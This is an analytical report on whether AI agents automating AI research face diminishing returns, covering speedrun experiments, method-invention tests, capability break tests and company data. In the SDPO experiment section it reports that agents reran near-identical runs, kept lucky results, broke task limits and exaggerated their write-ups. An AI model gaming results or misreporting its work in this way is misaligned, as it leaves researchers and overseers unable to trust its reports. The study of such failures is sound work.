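If β is two thirds, r for people is 1.5 at every level of spending. In the example above, the agents' r also starts near 1.5, but it falls to 0.97 after $5,000 of spending, 0.55 after $10,000 and 0.13 after $20,000. As spending on agents rises from $20,000 to $40,000, A grows by 3 percent in the model, whereas a forecaster who applied the human r would expect it to grow 2.8-fold.

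A second problem is that A in the Jones equation no longer describes how much work is left for agents. Two equally fast programs have the same A, even if people sped up one by inventing a new method and agents sped up the other by tuning every setting. An agent could still easily improve the first program, but not the second.

None of this rules out an intelligence explosion, because the ideas that agents find may help to build agents with a longer reach. Cunningham and Shetty work out the condition for that process to sustain itself:

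b · f > 1

where b is how much each newly found idea raises the next generation's reach, and f is how densely ideas are packed just above the current reach. If finding another 1 percent of the ideas raises the next model's reach by 1.2 units, and each unit exposes another 0.9 percent, the product is 1.08. Each generation then finds 8 percent more new ideas than the last, even though every single model hits a plateau. The human record provides an estimate of r, but neither b nor f.

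### Later models on a related problem

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, is the closest repeat of METR's experiment with newer models. The company did 153 runs with 18 models on another track of the speedrun, where the goal is to use as few training steps as possible. Agents had no internet access and started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, compared with 2,600 for the best human result. The table shows how much of that gap five of the models closed.

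| Model | Gap closed after a day | Gap closed by its best run | Length of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 was still improving after a week, although it took almost nine times as long to double its first day's gain. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the two best models in METR's test, were well behind. The best models differed from the rest more in how they ran experiments than in their ideas. They measured the noise in their results, repeated borderline tests, and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the program changed.

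Prime Intellect had no estimate of what the human progress cost, so it couldn't calculate an expenditure horizon. Its agents also started well behind the best human result, where the apple-picking model predicts they should do well. Opus 4.8 cut the number of steps by 8 percent from this baseline, compared with a 1.5 percent cut in training time in METR's test, which started near the record. The two tracks measure different things, but a larger gain from the weaker baseline is what we would expect if the agents' reach is limited. Prime Intellect was surprised to find no fundamentally new method in any of the runs.

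According to Prime Intellect, agents given about 2.7 days on Intology's NanoGPT-Bench recovered less than 10 percent of the progress humans made in five months.

### Inventing methods and answering open questions

Unlike speedruns, much of AI research has no single number to improve, and agents have done worse when they had to come up with a method or decide what would count as an answer.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as SDPO, which people had recently published. SDPO lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen it. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

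GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but its method slowed training. Correcting for the slowdown and excluding the parts that broke the task's limits reduced the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical training runs and kept the lucky results, and their write-ups exaggerated their findings.

The training data for newer models probably included the SDPO paper, but the models still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of SDPO without mentioning the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several bad results. Fable 5 couldn't match the original even when given the paper, so a lack of ideas isn't the only obstacle.

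The comparison is harsh because Epoch AI picked SDPO after it had succeeded, and many human teams with 3,000 hours of chip time would also have failed to invent anything as good. A fairer test would give the same budget to several human teams. The experiment also measures one endpoint for each model instead of a curve, so it can't be used to estimate r.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to review the results. An agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate funds for experiments. It did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

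Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. The agent dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. When automated reviewers criticised a draft, it mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the study. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The papers' scores weren't close to acceptance, though the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and two papers is a small sample.

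These failures would also flatten a curve of progress against spending, for reasons largely unrelated to the supply of ideas. An agent that stops early or keeps refining a bad design gains almost nothing from a larger budget.

### Where agents have beaten people

On narrow problems with quick feedback, agents have already gone beyond the best human work. Cunningham and Shetty collect several cases:

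- AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates and tests programs, sped up an important piece of the code that trains Gemini by 23 percent.
- TTT-Discover, which keeps training a model while it works on a problem, beat the best human versions of a program used in AlphaFold by more than 15 percent.
- The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on training code that he had already tuned himself. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together saved around 11 percent of the training time.

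Kirgis and colleagues list others, including agents that exceeded a human baseline in using weaker models to help train stronger ones.

These results clearly show that agents can do more than copy what people have done. They are weaker evidence about returns, because a success shows that agents reached a certain point but not how much work the next gain would have taken. Developers also publish successes far more readily than failures. Cunningham and Shetty note that many of the improvements were shallow compared with the best human ones. In the speedrun, two AI contributions each cut training time by about 1 percent, while Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's weights that people invented, cut it by 21 percent. Developers of much larger models have since adopted Muon.

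### Why the agents level off

An early plateau could mean that AI researchers have a lower λ than people, that they have a higher β, or that current models can't find some kinds of improvement. If λ is low, a company would gain little from running millions of agents. If β is high, progress would fade even if the agents worked alone. If the plateau comes from what current models can't find, it might disappear with the next release.

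A low λ doesn't explain METR's curves, because λ describes how much researchers duplicate one another's work when they work at the same time, and METR ran a single agent for longer and longer. Duplication would matter if a company ran a thousand of these agents together.

A high β fits even worse, at least if A is the right measure of research progress. β would have to be about 47 for an agent's progress to slow by half after a 1.5 percent gain in A. Doubling A would then make further progress 100 trillion times as hard. People had been improving the same code without needing more effort for each gain, so the problem itself can't have been getting harder that quickly.

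Limited reach is the best of the three explanations because it accounts for both the sudden slowdown and the difference between models released only months apart. There are also signs that the limit moves when companies use a succession of models alongside their staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, observed no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

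However, the limit could keep moving without ever disappearing. Agents could get further with tuning and code optimisation while remaining poor at inventing methods. Even if the limit does disappear, agents' r might differ from the human r, because they might exhaust a different set of ideas at a different rate.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The simplest experiment would run teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents for the same week, starting from the same code. Because A would hardly change in a week, the differences between teams would mostly reflect λ. If λ is 0.5, each tenfold increase in team size should multiply progress by about 3.2. If progress stopped rising beyond some size, the team would have reached the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. The experimenters would have to run the experiment once with a fixed total number of chips and once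 with a fixed number per agent, or they would confuse duplicated work with a shortage of computing power.

Another useful experiment would compare 100 agents working for one week with 10 agents working for ten weeks. Both teams would do the same amount of work, but if λ is 0.5, the smaller team should make about three times as much progress. If both teams stalled at the same point, limited reach would be the more likely cause.

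To distinguish limited reach from a high β, researchers could prepare two equally fast versions of a program, one improved by people and the other by agents, and give both to the same agent. The Jones equation predicts equal progress on both because A is the same. In the apple-picking example, if each version already contains a quarter of all the ideas, another $10,000 of agent work would add a further 19 percent of the ideas to the version improved by people, but only 4 percent to the version improved by agents.

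| Test | Low λ | High β | Limited reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same team works ten times as long | About ten times the progress | Much less than ten times | Almost no further progress |
| Agents switch to equally fast code that people improved | No change | No change | Fast progress resumes |

A newer model could then take over code that an older one could no longer improve. In a note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) distinguishes the score at which a model levels off from the money it needs to reach a fixed score. If the newer model levels off at the same score as the older one for a tenth of the price, it is cheaper but can't get a better result. If it scores well above that level, the older model's ability was what limited progress.

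Random assignment of budgets would make all of these comparisons more reliable. Prime Intellect extended only its most promising runs, which saved money but meant the long runs were partly selected for luck. An experimenter could instead randomly assign each run a normal or tenfold budget for the agent's thinking and, separately, a normal or tenfold budget for experiments. If only the extra experiments raised the plateau, the agents had been limited by computing power rather than ideas.

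Such a trial would need many runs. Two of Prime Intellect's runs with the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day, more than the 35-step difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5. Each group would need about 15 runs for a difference of 35 steps to be twice its standard error.

Another experiment would test whether past improvements could have been found in any order. Researchers could take the changes behind the speedrun's later records and add each one to much earlier code. If 50 changes worked independently, 50 teams might have found them in the time it took to find one. If each worked only once the previous one was in place, the research would have needed 50 rounds in sequence, however many teams took part.

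Prime Intellect's runs suggest that the order of changes matters at least sometimes. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that each made training worse alone but improved it together. Kimi K3 deleted two features that had produced its previous record because a later change had made them useless.

A late improvement may work in early code even if nobody could have thought of it at the time. To find out whether someone could have, researchers would have to give agents the early code and record which improvements they found and how much effort each took. If late improvements took the agents no more effort than early ones, people hadn't simply left the hardest ideas until last. The test fails if the agents can recall the improvements instead of discovering them. When METR started some trial runs from the speedrun's 12th record, Opus 4.7 recalled improvements from later records and applied them.

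## Whether data from 2024 to 2026 show a break

Experiments with AI agents have so far covered small problems, but AI systems also do a growing share of the real research at AI companies. If r is different for AI researchers, records from 2024 to 2026 might already show it. Progress clearly sped up over those years, but companies also put much more effort into research, so it is harder to tell whether r changed.

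### Three ways for progress to double

Suppose A and research effort have both been tripling every year, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.1. Suppose also that λ and β are both 0.6, so r is 1. Any of three changes could double A's growth rate to 2.2, so that A grows ninefold a year.

A company might introduce AI agents that multiply its research effort by 3.2 overnight, and then effort might go back to tripling every year. Progress would immediately become twice as fast, because 3.2^0.6 is about 2, but would then slow as problems get harder. Alternatively, AI labour might keep expanding, so that effort grows ninefold a year instead of threefold. Or effort might keep tripling while β falls to 0.3, because the problems get harder more slowly for AI researchers than for people, which would raise r to 2.

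The table shows the growth rate of A in each case, relative to its old value.

| Change | At first | After one year | After two years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort jumps 3.2-fold | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Effort grows ninefold a year | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| β halves | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Only the last row shows a break in r. The last two rows follow the same curve, which takes twice as long when β halves, so someone who saw only the growth of A and didn't know λ couldn't tell them apart. But the forecasts differ, because after full automation an r of 1 gives steady exponential growth and an r of 2 gives acceleration. An analyst therefore needs good records of effort as well as progress to detect a break in r.

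### The acceleration in time horizons

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. In the early trend, horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By early 2026, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months, nearly twice as often as in the early trend.

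Individual models are a poor guide to this trend. Anthropic gives horizons of four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. These figures imply a slowdown, from a doubling every 2.7 months in the first year to one every four months in the second. But the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. That interval implies a doubling time of anywhere from 2.2 to 6.6 months in the second year.

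The trend across many models is steadier. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects every model in the same proportion doesn't change the doubling time.

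An error that grows with task length does change the doubling time. Such an error would arise if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If typical people would take as long as METR's testers on the 1-hour tasks but twice as long on the longest ones, the horizon would actually have reached 32 hours, doubling every 3.2 months.

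Even a perfectly measured horizon wouldn't measure A, because larger training runs also raise the horizon and nobody knows how much algorithmic progress it takes to get from one-hour to two-hour tasks, or from ten hours to twenty. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement. If each doubling of task length requires less extra ability than the last, horizons will grow faster and faster while A grows at a constant rate.

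### When the measure changes

A series can also appear to break because researchers change what they measure. Most tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less (METR 2026). Early in 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the estimated rate of progress was much higher after this update. The longer tasks were needed because a test of mostly short tasks can't distinguish a very capable model from an extremely capable one. But an analyst who joined the old series to the new one could find a break on the date of the update even if the models had improved steadily.

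Estimates of algorithmic efficiency have the same problem. Listed by year of publication, they look like a takeoff.

| Year published | Growth in A per year | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3-fold | Pretraining, the initial training of a model |
| 2025 | 3.5-fold | The whole process, including later training |
| 2026 | 10-fold | The whole process, including later training |

On a logarithmic scale, tenfold growth is 2.1 times as fast as threefold growth. If effort triples every year, replacing the threefold estimate with the tenfold one would raise r from 1 to 2.1, about the same increase as when β halves in the example above. But the studies cover overlapping years, and much of the difference comes from what they count. The tenfold figure is a best guess by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who gives it an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

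Ho also doubts that better algorithms could explain growth this fast. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs and came out nearly six years apart, but tenfold growth a year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. He thinks better training data explains much of the gain, along with algorithms that help more at larger scale. If data is the main cause, research effort should include the people and companies that produce it. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, and an estimate that counts the resulting gain in A but omits this spending will overstate r.

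Most of these measures also favour tasks whose answers a computer can check, so they may miss slower progress in research judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for its November 2026 update, and its staff found none of the proposed evaluations useful.

### AI's share of the work

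Company figures leave little doubt that AI labour has grown quickly. At Anthropic, the amount of code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself, and rose more steeply in 2026. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of merged code before Claude Code came out in February 2025, and more than 80 percent by May 2026. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. At OpenAI, the share of research computing used for coding assistance also rose 100-fold.

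The older inputs to AI research, staff and chips, were also growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the supply of AI chips grew slightly faster.

These shares of work translate into smaller gains in research effort. If writing code once took a third of researchers' time, handing 80 percent of it to AI lets them do about 1.4 times as much work, before subtracting the time they spend reviewing its code. The gain is similar if AI completes 26 percent of all work without close supervision, provided that work is measured by how long people would have taken to do it. With staff making up a third of research effort, total effort rises by about 10 percent. These figures underestimate the gains because they omit AI's help with the remaining work and the projects nobody would have attempted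 without it.

Even if output rose fourfold, as Anthropic's researchers reported, total effort would rise only about 1.6-fold with the same weights. With λ at 0.6, algorithmic progress would be about 1.3 times as fast. Yet METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are growing about twice as fast as before. Taken at face value, the two figures suggest that AI gets more out of each unit of research effort than people did.

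The gap does not establish that λ or β changed, because any of three other things could have produced it. The researchers reported their gains in March 2026, while METR's assessment runs to October, by which time Anthropic had better models. The weight on staff comes from a period when companies spent little on AI labour. Capability measured on well-defined tasks may also have grown faster than A.

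### Why a break test has little power here

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. This ordinary break test is fairly good evidence that capability growth at Anthropic sped up, but it doesn't test whether r changed.

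According to Epoch AI, growth in the best score on the public index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent that October. Claude Code didn't exist yet, and AI wrote almost none of Anthropic's code. The pace of progress on the index therefore nearly doubled while people still did nearly all the research, so the more recent doubling isn't by itself a sign that returns change when AI does the research.

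Reasoning models probably caused the acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible trends, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later results. Three of the four capability measures had accelerated, and the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smooth curves did about as well on individual measures, so the data can't show whether progress changed suddenly or had been accelerating all along.

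The fourth measure, based on coding problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This may be because companies don't train models for such conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data and warns of "limited statistical power to detect a break".

Reasoning models also arrived together with heavier reinforcement learning and more computing for each answer. When several causes appear within a few months, a break test can date the change but can't show how much each one contributed. The effect of AI labour on the later speedup, in late 2025, is hard to isolate for the same reason. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to it.

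The break date is uncertain too, and moving it slightly can greatly change the estimated acceleration. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares two of Anthropic's own estimates. With a break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth in the index rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9-fold. With a break at Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3-fold. The second estimate depends heavily on one exceptional model, Claude Mythos Preview, which came out two months after Opus 4.6.

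A test of r itself would be even weaker. The Chow test would need enough observations of both A and effort on each side of the break. Ho's interval for the growth of A implies a standard error of about 1.3 on the logarithmic scale, while the doubling in the worked example is a change of only 1.1. If there were one estimate this precise from before the break and an independent one from after it, their difference would have a standard error of about 1.8, and the test would usually fail to detect a true doubling. The standard errors of both estimates would have to fall by more than two thirds for the doubling to reach two standard errors of the difference.

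Some of the error would be the same in both periods and cancel out. But estimates of the computing used to train models have become less certain since 2024, which adds new error in the period when a break might appear. Dividing by the growth rate of research effort, which is also uncertain, adds more error.

### The data companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues identify three main gaps in the data: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside companies, how research spending is split among people, data, experiments and AI labour, and how much models contribute to research. The spending shares could determine whether the data show a break. Suppose the growth rate of A has doubled to 2.2, staff and experiment compute each grow at 1.1, and AI labour grows 100-fold in a year, a rate of 4.6. If AI labour averages 5 percent of research spending, effort grows at about 1.3 and the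 ratio of growth rates gives an r of 1.7. If AI labour averages 31 percent, effort grows at 2.2 and r is still 1.

The table lists the company records that would help most.

| Data | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Spending on staff, data, experiments and AI labour over time | How fast research effort grew |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | A second estimate of the growth in effort |
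| Efficiency gains since 2024, measured at several scales | Whether A grew through new algorithms or larger training runs |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How much progress came from AI researchers |
| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate | Whether head counts reflect research labour |

Some of these would be cheap to provide. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and describes three as relatively straightforward for companies to track: the number of researchers, the division of computing between activities, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. Measuring efficiency could cost more, because a company might have to train extra models that it would never use.

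Steady growth in research staff would not show that AI was doing little of the research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that automation can make people more valuable while they still do the tasks AI can't. A company could therefore keep hiring until shortly before full automation.

They suggest that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but hide differences between companies. Those differences are useful because the whole industry adopted reasoning models at around the same time, while companies may have adopted AI labour at different rates. If progress sped up most at the companies that used the most AI labour, that labour would be a more likely cause than a change that affected every company, such as reasoning models.

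Even better records might be hard to interpret. METR, which saw much of Anthropic's private evidence, reports that many of the redacted findings had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine the findings. Companies could make the evidence easier to interpret by giving new models to different research teams on different, randomly chosen dates. Analysts would then know when each team's AI labour changed, and they could use the teams still waiting for a new model to estimate how much progress had sped up for other reasons.
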